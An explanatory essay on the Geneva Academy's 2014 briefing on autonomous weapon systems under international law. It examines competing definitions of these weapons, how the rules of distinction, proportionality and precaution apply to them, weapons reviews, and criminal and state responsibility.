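# The Geneva Academy's 2014 Briefing "Autonomous Weapon Systems under International Law"

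## Origins of the briefing and its definition of an autonomous weapon, 2012 to 2014

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself once a person activates it. In November 2014, after two years of public argument over such weapons, the Geneva Academy of International Humanitarian Law and Human Rights published *Autonomous weapon systems under international law* (Weizmann and Costas Trascasas, 2014), a 27-page study of how existing law applies to them. It is No. 8 in the Academy's briefing series and is intended for government officials, non-governmental organisations (NGOs) and legal practitioners. Nathalie Weizmann wrote the text in a personal capacity while at Columbia Law School in New York. Milena Costas Trascasas contributed to it, and the Swiss foreign ministry supported the research.

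The briefing grew out of a project that also covered armed drones. According to the Geneva Academy's project page, *Armed Drones and Autonomous Weapon Systems under International Law*, Stuart Casey-Maslen was the third member of the research team. The briefing covers the law on when one state may use force against another, the law of policing, the law of war, the legal review of new weapons, and accountability.

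Most of the argument concerns international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict and binds both sides, regardless of who started the war. Its main written rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and that the United States has never joined. The Geneva-based International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) promotes IHL and publishes interpretations of it that governments take seriously but are not bound by. The diplomacy takes place under a different treaty, the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose protocols ban or restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

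### The debate from 2012 to 2014

The idea of a ban came early, and partly from people who had worked against landmines and cluster bombs. In a text of March 2012 that Bobillier excerpts for the ICRC's online casebook, three members of the British NGO Article 36 argued that landmines and armed robots share a basic design: each answers a signal, whether the pressure of a foot or a shape on an infrared sensor, with automatic violence. (The group takes its name from the article of Additional Protocol I that requires states to review new weapons.)

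That November, Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, brought the demand to a much larger audience. The report cited predictions that fully autonomous weapons could arrive within 20 to 30 years, argued that such machines could never meet the requirements of IHL, and asked states to prohibit them by treaty before anyone built one.

Two days later the US Department of Defense published its own rules, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), usually cited as Directive 3000.09. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) described it as the first policy any country had announced on fully autonomous weapons. The Directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it mainly sorts weapons into approval routes.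 Some kinds go through ordinary procurement, while all others need the consent of two under secretaries of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary may waive these requirements, except the legal review, in cases of urgent military need. Gubrud's *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), written for a group of academics who wanted a ban, said the Directive looked at first glance like "a stony rejection" of their call, since it presumed that the United States would go ahead with autonomous weapons.

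Heyns (2013) proposed a middle course in the UN *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, asking states for national moratoria and the UN for a high-level panel. In support of a pause, Heyns reasoned that nobody knows enough about a technology's risks to regulate it well before it exists, and that once it exists the interests behind it may be too strong to control. The Human Rights Council discussed the report on 30 May 2013, its first debate on the subject according to UNA-UK's *UN report calls for moratorium on development of Killer Robots*.

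According to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*, a coalition called the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in April 2013, and 117 CCW states agreed in November 2013 to hold a meeting of experts in May 2014. The states called their subject lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS. In December 2013 the Academy and the UN Institute for Disarmament Research held an expert meeting that fed into the briefing. The ICRC held its own meeting in March 2014 with 21 states and 13 independent experts, and reported afterwards that there was no internationally agreed definition of autonomous weapon systems (ICRC 2014).

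The CCW meeting ran from 13 to 16 May 2014. Much of the accessible record comes from supporters of a ban, among them Wareham (2014), the campaign's coordinator, who compiled a report from notes and national statements. This matters for an often repeated claim about "meaningful human control" over attacks. Reaching Critical Will's *Autonomous weapons firmly on international agenda* presents such control as the main common ground and describes an emerging consensus. According to the same article, the chair's report was more cautious, noting that many delegations thought the notion could be useful.

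Weizmann and Costas Trascasas tabulate the positions of 15 states, which vary widely. Austria wanted states with development programmes to freeze them and other states not to start. Germany held that humans must keep control over the decision to kill. France, whose ambassador chaired the May meeting, declared that it neither had nor planned to acquire robotic weapons that could fire on their own, a statement of intent that did not change the law. The United States pointed to its Directive and thought it too early to say where the talks should lead. Britain had assured its parliament in 2013 that weapons would always be under human control. Article 36, in a paper for the May delegates, replied in effect that such an assurance means little until a government explains what the control consists of.

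### The competing definitions

To "select and engage" a target is to decide that a particular object or person will be hit, and then to hit it. The "loop" is the cycle of choosing a target and firing, and Human Rights Watch classified robotic weapons by the human's role in this cycle. With a human in the loop, the weapon fires only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can override it. With a human out of the loop, it acts without human input. In a statement issued during the CCW meeting, the ICRC (2014) focused on the tasks a machine takes over, and placed the central problem in the possible absence of human control over the "critical functions" of identifying and attacking targets.

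| Source | Test for an autonomous weapon | If an operator can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense, 2012 | Once activated, selects and engages targets "without further intervention by a human operator" | Still autonomous, in a sub-class called "human-supervised" |
| Human Rights Watch, 2012 | Selects targets and delivers force with no human input ("fully autonomous") | Counts only if supervision is so limited that the human is effectively out of the loop |
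| Heyns, 2013 | Nearly the same words as the US test | Counts in effect if the power to override is nominal |
| ICRC, 2014 | Performs the critical functions of identifying and attacking targets | The phrase alone does not settle it |
| Weizmann and Costas Trascasas, 2014 | "can select and engage targets without a human override" | Outside the class |

Heyns wrote that the Pentagon and Human Rights Watch both endorsed one widely used definition. The right-hand column shows that they used the same sentence but disagreed about which systems it covered. The US glossary adds a second sentence that expressly includes systems an operator can override. Weizmann and Costas Trascasas quote only the first, so a reader could think the US definition is much closer to the briefing's than it is.

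The briefing's definition identifies a class of weapon without explaining what autonomy is. In this it resembles the US approach, which, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024), depends on the operator's role and hardly at all on how sophisticated the machine is. Heyns, by contrast, distinguished automatic systems, which work in a structured and predictable setting, from autonomous ones, which can cope with an open one. *Autonomous Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* (Sassóli, 2014), an article on which the briefing draws heavily, cites a definition based on whether a weapon can learn or adapt its functioning as circumstances change. Leaving out an account of autonomy is attractive to lawyers because the rules apply to attacks, and lawyers can apply them without first settling a dispute among engineers. However, the definition then relies heavily on the word "select"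 without explaining what selecting involves.

Later definitions have kept the term "intervention" more than "override". Human Rights Watch (2023) found that when the Pentagon reissued its Directive in 2023, it changed the old definition only by removing the word "human" before "operator", and the new text still defines an operator as a person. Sari (2026) reports that most definitions are still based on selecting and engaging targets without human intervention.

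### What the word "override" excludes

A gun that defends a warship against missiles can fire without anyone choosing the target. Once a sailor switches it to automatic, its radar detects an incoming object, its computer checks the object's speed and course against stored criteria, and the gun fires, all within seconds. Another sailor watches a screen and can stop the firing.

The Pentagon's Directive treats a supervised system that defends a crewed ship or base against sudden or massed attack as an autonomous weapon, but requires only ordinary approval for it so long as it does not select human beings as targets. Weizmann and Costas Trascasas do not consider such a system an autonomous weapon, because the crew can override it. At least thirty countries had defences with a supervised mode of this kind in the mid-2010s, so their definition excludes a large part of the existing technology from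 the discussion.

Drawing the line there has some merit. While a person can still call off an attack, they have a legal duty to do so if the target turns out to be civilian, and the hard questions about machines and law mostly arise once no one can. But an override may not work in practice. Heyns pointed out that a robot's processing may take nanoseconds and that the supervisor may have no practical access to the information behind it, in which case humans are "de facto out of the loop". Even some supporters of these weapons agreed. Human Rights Watch quotes Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer, warning that oversight fails if the operator is a mere rubber stamp.

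The briefing's definition, read by itself, does not specify what counts as an override. If any stop button is enough, a manufacturer can take a weapon out of the autonomous class by fitting one. If the operator must have a real chance to use it, the ship's gun may be autonomous against a supersonic missile but not against a slow drone, and the class then describes engagements more than weapons. Radio links raise a similar problem. An armed drone has an override until someone jams the signal, and if it kept choosing targets after that, it would change class in mid-flight. The Pentagon wrote a rule for a related case, under which a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed craft must not pick new targets when communications fail.

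### Weapons that already find their own targets

The briefing's statements about how its definition applies to weapons that existed in 2014 are hard to reconcile. Weizmann and Costas Trascasas write that, as they understand it, none of the existing systems they name selects and engages targets autonomously. But they also report that Brimstone, a British anti-tank missile, finds targets unaided.

Article 36's paper explains how Brimstone finds a target after launch. The missile's radar seeker scans for objects and compares each return with a target signature in its memory. It rejects whatever does not match and keeps searching until it finds a valid target or destroys itself. The crew can program it to begin searching only at a given point, or to accept targets only inside a designated box. These limits did not satisfy the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, which required a person to monitor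 the engagement until impact, so further mechanisms for human oversight were added. In its original mode, though, the missile selects the vehicle and nobody can stop it, which fits the briefing's definition almost exactly.

The Pentagon classes "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics and procedures that make it likely that the seeker will encounter only targets a person has already chosen. That person may choose a group of targets, so if a commander picks a tank column and the missile picks the tank, a human still counts as having made the selection. This reasoning is open to dispute, but Weizmann and Costas Trascasas could have used it to defend their sentence about existing systems if they had accepted a much less demanding idea of human choice.

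Box 4 of the briefing treats target-sensing submunitions, small charges that a shell or bomb releases over an area, as autonomous weapons that a treaty already regulates. Each one searches for an object matching set parameters, such as the heat of an armoured vehicle's engine, and fires a slug of metal at the first match. The commander chooses the area and has no control after that. The advocacy group Article 36 noted that a tractor, a lorry or a school bus might also match, and that neither manufacturers nor governments had published tests showing how often this happens.

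The treaty, the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, regulates these weapons by exempting some of them from its ban. A munition is exempt if it holds fewer than ten submunitions and each one weighs more than four kilograms, is designed to detect and engage a single target object, and has electronic self-destruct and self-deactivation devices. The exemption covers the German SMArt 155 artillery shell, which carries two submunitions, but not the American CBU-105 bomb, which releases forty.

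Box 4 applies the briefing's definition correctly, because the submunition selects and engages targets and nobody can override it. The sentence about existing systems therefore has to be rejected, or at least limited to the larger platforms. The ICRC's record of its March 2014 meeting supports that reading. The Chinese edition, *自主武器系统* (2014), states that weapons with great autonomy in the critical functions were already in use, under tight limits on their tasks, targets and surroundings, but that highly sophisticated machines that set their own course did not yet exist.

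If Box 4 is accepted, a parachuted submunition with a heat sensor counts as an autonomous weapon, while the far more capable gun on the warship does not. It also becomes difficult to say why a landmine, which nobody can override either, should be excluded. The Pentagon excludes mines by name, but the briefing would have to define "selecting" in a way that rules them out. Box 4 also shows that states have accepted by treaty a weapon that chooses its own target, which is hard to reconcile with the view that every such weapon is unlawful in itself. The conditions they attached concern number, weight and self-destruction. None limits how large an area a submunition may search or for how long, and according to Article 36, a commander's control over such a weapon largely depends on those two factors.

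## The November 2014 analysis: when an autonomous weapon may be used

Weizmann and Costas Trascasas begin with the law on force between states. The UN Charter forbids one state to use force against another unless the Security Council has authorised it or the state is defending itself against an armed attack. They worry that governments would go to war more readily if they could send machines instead of soldiers, since fewer of their own people would die, but they find that autonomous weapons do not change the Charter's rules. That seems right, because a state with no legal ground for an attack does not gain one by sending machines.

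Human rights law sets much stricter limits on force in policing than the law of war sets in combat. A soldier may shoot an enemy combatant who poses no immediate danger, but a police officer may kill intentionally only when there is no other way to protect life, and must try arrest or milder force where either would work. The same limits bind soldiers doing police work, such as controlling a crowd in occupied territory. Weizmann and Costas Trascasas conclude that an autonomous weapon used for policing would have to judge whether someone posed a threat to life and be able to choose capture over killing. The capture requirement alone rules out most of the weapons that states were debating in 2014, since a missile cannot arrest anyone, however good its sensors.

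Most of the analysis concerns armed conflict and the three IHL rules on attacks: distinction, proportionality and precautions.

### Distinction

An attacker may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Under Article 52 of Additional Protocol I, an object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A tank will usually meet this test, but a lorry that an army has borrowed to carry troops meets it only while it is carrying them.

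People are harder to classify. A civilian loses protection only while directly participating in hostilities, and whether an act counts as direct participation often depends on motive. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025, gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. The theft would look the same on camera whatever the motive, but a thief out for personal gain remains protected, while one who steals to help the enemy becomes a lawful target for as long as the participation lasts.

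Combatants are also protected from attack once they clearly express an intention to surrender or are incapacitated by wounds or sickness, provided they do nothing hostile and do not try to escape. There is no agreed signal for surrender. According to the ICRC, Canada and the United States are among the states that treat a white flag as a request to negotiate, while Belgium and France treat it as surrender. A sensor may also fail to distinguish a soldier putting down a rifle from one about to raise it.

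Weizmann and Costas Trascasas draw on the work of William Boothby, a former Royal Air Force lawyer. Boothby thought machines could learn to recognise objects such as tanks and artillery, which have fairly stable shapes and signatures. He expected machines to take much longer to learn to tell an able-bodied soldier from a wounded one, or a civilian from a fighter.

Article 50 requires an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian to presume that they are. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a reply to Human Rights Watch, Schmitt (2013) explained that slight doubt does not trigger the presumption. The doubt must be enough to make a reasonable attacker in the same circumstances hesitate. Weizmann and Costas Trascasas quote Schmitt as saying that an algorithm able to measure such doubt would be "hugely" challenging to develop (the article on the journal's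 website has "highly"). The briefing omits his next point, that the computation is "theoretically achievable". Sensors that identified a target as a child would lower the estimated probability that it was a combatant, and sensors that saw it fire a weapon would raise it.

Schmitt thought it harder to decide how much doubt should stop an attack. A soldier may tolerate more doubt in battle than in a quiet district, so the operator would have to set the limit to suit the conditions. Setting it unreasonably high would make the attacks indiscriminate. But an operator who sets the limit before launch has to predict how intense the fighting will be when the weapon finds a possible target. *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems and Their Compatibility with International Humanitarian Law* (2018) also attributes the difficulty of distinction to subjective judgement and doubt.

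Schmitt's case against a ban does not depend on solving any of this, because a weapon that cannot tell civilians from combatants can still be used lawfully where there are no civilians, for example against tanks in remote desert or warships far from shipping routes. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) makes the related argument that critics misunderstand the principle of distinction and define autonomous weapons too broadly. Schmitt is right, but a person, rather than the machine, must then determine that the area is free of civilians and correctly predict how long it will stay that way.

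Supporters of these weapons add that people are bad at distinction too. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner because they believed it was descending to attack, although the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing. Schmitt used the case to argue that keeping a human in the loop does not prevent every error. Sassóli, who had seen many violations by people in actual wars, hoped that machines would comply with the law better, since a robot feels neither hatred nor fear and can wait to fire until its target's status is clear. The *Vincennes* case supports this hope for things a machine can measure, such as altitude, but offers little support for it in cases of surrender, where the machine would have to interpret a gesture.

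### Proportionality

An attack on a lawful target is still unlawful if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The attacker has to forecast both the harm and the advantage, then weigh them against each other.

Armed forces already calculate much of the civilian harm expected from an attack. Schmitt describes a procedure called collateral damage estimation, which estimates civilian casualties from the weapon's precision and blast, the tactics, the construction of nearby buildings and the probability that civilians are inside. The estimate determines how senior the approving officer must be, but not whether the attack would be lawful. Schmitt had no doubt that a machine could run such a calculation, and *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems and Their Compatibility with International Humanitarian Law* also treats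 expected civilian harm as relatively objective.

Military advantage is different because it depends on the state of the war. In Schmitt's example, an attack on a command post is expected to kill five civilians. Early in the war, the attack yields a large advantage. When the enemy is close to defeat, the same attack yields much less, though the building and the casualty estimate are the same. A machine would need to account for the state of the campaign to detect the difference, and even then there is no common unit for comparing civilian lives with military advantage. Boothby doubted that machines could make such evaluative judgements. Weizmann and Costas Trascasas accept that a computer can do part of the estimate but see the weighing as a human task.

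To get around the problem, Schmitt proposed that a person decide in advance how much civilian harm is generally acceptable for destroying a tank. The machine would not fire if it calculated that an attack would cause more harm than that. Operators would adjust the limit as the war changed. More advanced software might raise it when the machine found a concentration of tanks, or lower it when a tank was driving away from the front. Schmitt thought the initial limit would have to be very conservative, because whoever set it would not know the circumstances of the attack.

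Sassóli saw a possible benefit in having to program such limits. Engineers cannot code "excessive" without criteria, so states that wanted these weapons might finally have to agree on objective criteria, which human commanders could also use. This assumes that governments would rather state openly how many civilian deaths they accept for a given target than keep the discretion they have now. Each government could instead write its own figures into secret software.

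The ICRC's 2025 paper requires "context-specific human assessment and judgement" of whether an attack is lawful. In Schmitt's scheme a human also makes this judgement, but the two differ over how general it may be. For example, a person who sets one limit for all tanks in a sector is making a decision without considering any particular tank or the village next to it.

Weizmann and Costas Trascasas conclude that humans must assess proportionality before launch, and that their assessment must remain valid for as long as the weapon operates. Lawyers disagree about when an attack begins, which partly determines how demanding this requirement is. The ICRC holds that each engagement is a separate attack, and that all of them begin when a person activates the weapon. If they began later, the rules would first apply when no human was deciding anything. The paper cites the CCW's amended protocol on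 mines, which applies several rules on attacks when soldiers lay a mine. On this reading, the commander must be satisfied at activation that every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, taking account of all reasonably foreseeable changes across the whole area and period of operation.

### Precautions in attack

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires "constant care" to spare civilians and turns this into specific duties. An attacker must:

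- do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective;
- take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and tactics, so as to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm;
- refrain from launching an attack that may be expected to be disproportionate;
- cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is protected or the harm would be excessive;
- give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit;
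- where several targets offer a similar advantage, choose the one likely to endanger civilians least.

"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. According to Schmitt, verification requires more than the autonomous weapon's sensors if a surveillance drone could first narrow down where the enemy is and sending it made military sense. In that case, the attacker could not lawfully rely on those sensors alone.

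The choice of weapon may matter even more. Schmitt concludes that using an autonomous weapon would be unlawful if a weapon under human control would achieve the same result with less civilian harm and without significant risk to its operator. Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer, pointed out that an autonomous weapon may sometimes protect civilians better, for instance because it strikes more precisely, and that a commander who has one available may then have to use it. Neither Schmitt nor Thurnher could point to a fielded system that had shown such an advantage over a human operator in complex surroundings, so in 2014 this was an argument against ruling such weapons out.

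The duty to cancel or suspend an attack is the hardest to apply to autonomous weapons. It continues after launch and applies when a problem "becomes apparent", without specifying to whom. Under the briefing's definition no human can override the weapon, so once it is active, the attack stops only if the weapon detects the problem. On a literal reading, a commander could avoid the duty by using a weapon too simple to detect problems. Boothby's approach was to have people take the precautions before the mission and confine the weapon to places and periods in which their conclusions would hold. The ICRC addresses this loophole more directly, holding that using an autonomous weapon does not excuse an attacker from precautions that would have been feasible with a different one. If a supervised weapon was available and would have let someone call off the strike, the attacker may have had to choose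 it.

### A worked example: six hours of searching for radars

The following case is invented. A commander releases an autonomous system to search a square 10 km by 10 km for enemy radars and destroy any it finds within six hours. No one can recall it. At launch the staff expect no civilians in the square. In the fourth hour, 40 displaced people stop to rest beside a radar, and the system detects it.

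The radar is still a lawful target. The ICRC classes military radars as military objectives by nature, so their status hardly depends on how they are being used, and people resting nearby do not change it. An attack could violate the rule of distinction if the square also contained a weather or airport radar whose signals the system could not tell from military ones.

The 40 people matter to the proportionality assessment. Expected civilian harm was zero when the system was launched, but an officer looking at the scene in the fourth hour might expect ten deaths. Whether ten deaths are excessive depends on the military advantage of destroying the radar. It may be guiding missiles against a major air operation due that night, or it may be one of several covering the same empty sector. The ICRC allows an attacker trying to destroy a whole air-defence system to count each radar's contribution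 to that aim, which could increase the advantage considerably. The autonomous system does not assess any of this, and if its seeker homes in on radar signals, it cannot detect the people.

Proportionality depends on what the attacker expects, so the commander has not necessarily broken the law if the strike goes ahead. That depends on whether the staff should have foreseen that civilians might arrive. In uninhabited desert, with no fighting nearby to displace people, six hours might be defensible. If a road crosses the square and a town 15 km away is under bombardment, the absence of civilians at launch is not enough, because people are likely to come down that road. By the standard Weizmann and Costas Trascasas set, the assessment stopped being valid in the fourth hour, while the weapon was still running.

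Under the rules on precautions, a lawyer would first ask what else the commander could have used. If a drone with a live video link was available and could have reached the radars without much added risk, the commander probably had a duty to use it as the less harmful weapon, because its operator would have seen the group and waited for it to move on. If enemy jamming made a video link useless, the autonomous system might have been the only practical option, and the commander's remaining precautions would have been the limits set before launch.

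Weizmann and Costas Trascasas discuss limits on time, place and target. The first two can reduce the risk to civilians. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance in any hour that civilians will arrive beside a given radar and stay there. The chance that they are present is then 2 per cent after one hour and about 11 per cent after six. If the square contains five radars and the chances are independent, the chance that civilians are beside at least one of them after six hours is about 45 per cent. A commander who knew roughly where one radar was could instead limit the search to one hour and an area of 2 km by 2 km. This would shrink the area from 100 square kilometres to four and return the risk to 2 per cent, and the system would shut down long before the fourth hour.

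Restricting the system's targets to sources of one type of military radar signal protects the weather station and the airport, but not people resting beside a radar of that type. To protect them without a human watching, the system would need a sensor that detects people and an instruction not to fire when it detects any. This amounts to Schmitt's preset limit with the acceptable harm set at zero, and a machine that could follow it reliably would partly justify Sassóli's hope.

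In its next briefing, No. 9, the Geneva Academy again called on people to limit every attack in time and place, so that they can recognise changed circumstances and adjust in time. Such limits allow this only if someone checks the situation between one period and the next. Six one-hour missions, launched one after another without rechecking the area, would leave the 40 people no safer than a single six-hour mission.

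### Present practice

The ICRC reports that armed forces typically use autonomous weapons only against missiles and other projectiles, radars and warships, mostly where civilians are absent or kept out. Many of the systems are fixed in place, and a person supervises almost all of them in real time and can intervene. Mines, which the ICRC counts as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, are the large exception, and armed forces have used them with far less restraint. The paper also warns that militaries are widening the range of targets and situations for autonomous weapons, and are developing swarms and offensive systems such as loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target.

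If this account is accurate, the usual practice stays well within the limits that Weizmann and Costas Trascasas discuss, but the ICRC offers little evidence for the account. It gives no source for its statement that people supervise almost all of these weapons, and its next sentence, on defensive guns and vehicle protection systems, is based on a February 2015 working paper. Its sources for the newer trends include a UN panel's 2021 report on Libya, which described loitering munitions programmed to attack without a data link to their operators. The panel did not make clear whether any had attacked this way.

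The ICRC also counts supervised systems as autonomous, so the reassuring part of the record mostly concerns weapons that the briefing's definition leaves out.

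## The November 2014 analysis: review before use and responsibility after harm

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I applies to a state developing or buying a weapon, years before the rules on attacks apply to a commander who has it. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine "whether its employment would, in some or all circumstances, be prohibited" by international law. Heyns called this internal government review introspection that depends on a state's good faith, since no outsider inspects the result.

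### Who must review, what and when

The United States, Israel, India, Pakistan and some other states are not parties to the Protocol, so the article does not bind them. Lawyers disagree about whether they have the same duty under customary law, which binds states regardless of treaties. The ICRC argues that because states may not use unlawful weapons, they must find out whether a new weapon is unlawful. In *Out of the Loop*, Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) agreed about weapons themselves but saw no consensus on new methods of using them. A sceptic can reply that states must avoid unlawful weapons but may decide for themselves how to do so.

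The dispute matters little for the United States, which reviews its weapons anyway. (Heyns says its formal reviews began in 1947, probably a mistake for 1974, when the Pentagon issued its first instruction on them.) Few of the Protocol's more than 170 parties have ever described a review procedure, which is a bigger weakness.

A "means" of warfare is the device, and a "method" is the way forces use it. Weizmann and Costas Trascasas hold that a state should review a weapon during development, before acquisition and again after any modification that changes what it does. Review after modification may be the most demanding for autonomous weapons, because a software update can remove a drone's need for an operator's approval without visibly changing the aircraft.

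More recent writers disagree about what counts as a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, published after a presidential order of June 2026, proposes a separate weapon-system classification for the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and determines when to strike. The ICRC's 2025 paper excludes from its scope computer tools that only help people make decisions. If the CSIS proposal were adopted, reviewers would have to examine targeting software shared by several weapons, and re-examine it whenever an update changed how it selected targets.

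### The tests a reviewer applies

Two of the tests have little to do with autonomy. The ban on superfluous injury and unnecessary suffering mainly concerns what a munition does to a human body, and ordinary bullets cause the same wounds whether a machine or a soldier fires them. The ban on widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment also depends mostly on the munition.

By contrast, a weapon is banned as indiscriminate by nature if its user cannot direct it at a specific military objective, or cannot limit its effects as the law requires. For an ordinary guided bomb, the reviewer checks how close it lands to the point that a person chose. An autonomous weapon selects that point itself, so it may hit exactly what it aims at and still be impossible to direct at military objectives if it cannot recognise them. The reviewer therefore has to assess its target recognition,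 as they would assess accuracy for other weapons.

How accurately a system must recognize targets depends on its surroundings. Suppose, for illustration, that a system correctly identifies 95 per cent of tanks and mistakes 1 per cent of civilian vehicles for tanks. In a region with 20 tanks and 2,000 civilian vehicles, it would on average select 19 tanks and 20 civilian vehicles, so more than half its targets would be unlawful. In a desert with 20 tanks and ten civilian vehicles, the same system would still select 19 tanks on average, but it would select a civilian vehicle only about once in ten missions.

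This is why a review can approve a weapon for restricted conditions only. Article 36 refers to "some or all" circumstances, and Weizmann and Costas Trascasas accept that a reviewer may clear a system for the open sea, for example, and forbid its use near towns. Schmitt and Thurnher, who were on the opposite side of the debate over a ban, took a similar position. They expected some autonomous weapons to be unlawful in themselves, but most to be unlawful only when someone used them wrongly. Such restrictions work only if the people in the field know about them. A commander who does not know that the reviewer assumed ten civilian vehicles, rather than 2,000, cannot respect the condition.

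The remaining test comes from the Martens Clause, named after the Russian diplomat who proposed it in 1899. In cases no treaty covers, the clause protects people under the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. Heyns feared that removing humans from the decision to kill would also remove humanity from it. Human Rights Watch went further in its 2018 report *Heed the Call*, which, according to the group's *Reviewing the Record* (2019), showed that fully autonomous weapons violate both parts of the clause.

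Schmitt objected that the Martens Clause only fills gaps in the law, and that existing treaties already regulate attacks in detail. That is a good reason not to treat the clause as a ban by itself. But those treaties do not address whether a person must make the decision to kill, so there may be a gap for the clause to fill. It is uncertain what the clause would require, because public conscience has no agreed measure, and a government lawyer reviewing a missile is badly placed to determine it from opinion polls and diplomatic statements. The ICRC left the clause out of its 2025 legal analysis.

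### What a review can miss

Weizmann and Costas Trascasas doubt that testing can cover everything an autonomous weapon might do, and statistics support their doubt. If a system completes 3,000 independent trials without an error, its testers can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below 1 in 1,000, but only in conditions like those of the trials. The result means little if the enemy paints its lorries white or snow changes how vehicles look.

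A system that keeps learning in the field raises a harder problem, because the weapon a commander uses may no longer be the one the lawyers approved. The ICRC holds that a weapon whose functioning changes after activation, so that the user cannot understand or predict it, is potentially indiscriminate by nature, and it wants a treaty to ban unpredictable systems. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), in a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), concluded that using a weapon whose behaviour nobody can sufficiently foresee would most likely be unlawful. Neither standard quantifies how much foresight is enough. Reviewers could at least treat any learning after approval as a modification and require the manufacturer to freeze the software until they had reviewed it again.

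Once a government has spent years and large sums on a system, its officials and contractors have an interest in a favourable review. An early review reduces this pressure, but the reviewer then has little more than a design to judge. The obvious answer is to review twice, as the Pentagon already does in its separate policy review.

No rule requires a state to publish its reviewers' findings. Heyns accepted this and instead asked governments to be more open about their procedures. On publishing policies, Weizmann and Costas Trascasas cite *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2014), in which Anderson, Reisner and Waxman considered calls to prohibit the weapons as such misguided. A published procedure shows that a state has one, but outsiders still cannot tell whether it has ever blocked a weapon.

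### The individual criminal route

Suppose an army sends an autonomous system to destroy ammunition lorries on a supply road. The system mistakes a bus for a lorry and kills twelve civilians. The staff had never checked whether buses used the road, although they easily could have, so the attack violated the legal rules on precautions. The question is who is responsible for it.

To convict the officer who launched the system, a prosecutor has to prove what the officer intended or knew, as well as that someone died. The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians. This officer meant to hit lorries. It is also a war crime to launch an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm, but the officer did not know about the bus. Failing to check was careless, and carelessness alone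 does not amount to either crime.

The answer would change if the same system had hit three buses the week before and the officer had launched it again on the same road. Recklessness, which means seeing a serious risk and accepting it, falls between these cases. Additional Protocol I makes it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully", and the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia read that word to include recklessness. In the Bemba case in 2009, judges of the International Criminal Court read the general rule on intent in their own statute as excluding recklessness. An officer who knew that the system mistook one bus in five for a lorry might therefore be convicted or acquitted depending on the court.

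Superiors can be guilty of crimes their subordinates commit if they knew or should have known about them and did nothing. This rule does not solve the problem because it requires a subordinate who committed a crime, and a machine cannot commit one, nor did the officer in the example.

Programmers are even further removed from the harm. Schmitt and Thurnher, whom the briefing quotes on designers, argued that people can still be responsible when no human takes part in a particular engagement. Someone who programs a weapon to commit war crimes is accountable for them, and so is a commander who knows of the programming and uses the weapon anyway. This is correct, but it covers the easy case, in which the programmer intends the crime. The programmer of the bus-killing system made an honest mistake, perhaps years before the war began, and shared the code with hundreds of colleagues.

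### The corporate criminal route

The International Criminal Court can try only human beings, so a case against the manufacturer would have to go to a national court in a country whose criminal law covers companies. The prosecutor would need to show that the company had the required state of mind. In some legal systems, a senior manager's knowledge can count as the company's own. Under Australian federal law, the prosecutor can also establish the company's state of mind by proving that its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the offence.

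Either approach could work against a firm that hid test results showing its system confused buses with lorries. Both fail when knowledge of the faults is divided among employees, as when one engineer knows of a weak sensor, another knows of a gap in the training images, and nobody knows of both. Prosecution also faces a political obstacle, because the state best placed to prosecute the manufacturer is usually its home state, which may have paid for the weapon, approved it under Article 36 and used it.

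### State responsibility and the plea of force majeure

A claim against the state avoids most of these problems. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the general rules in 2001. The conduct must be attributable to the state and must breach an obligation the state owes.

Attribution is simple in the example. Soldiers launched the system, and soldiers are organs of the state, which answers for them even when they exceed their orders. There is no need to decide whether the machine was an agent. The general rules on breach do not require intent or negligence unless the particular obligation does. The duty to take feasible precautions requires care, and the army failed to take care. The state is therefore responsible and must make reparation, even without proof that any individual had a guilty mind.

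The state's responsibility would be less certain if the staff had studied the traffic, tested the system and chosen a night with no scheduled buses. The twelve deaths might then involve no breach of the duty of precaution. Lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake about a target still violates the rule of distinction. If it does not, the state would have committed no wrong to answer for, despite the terrible harm.

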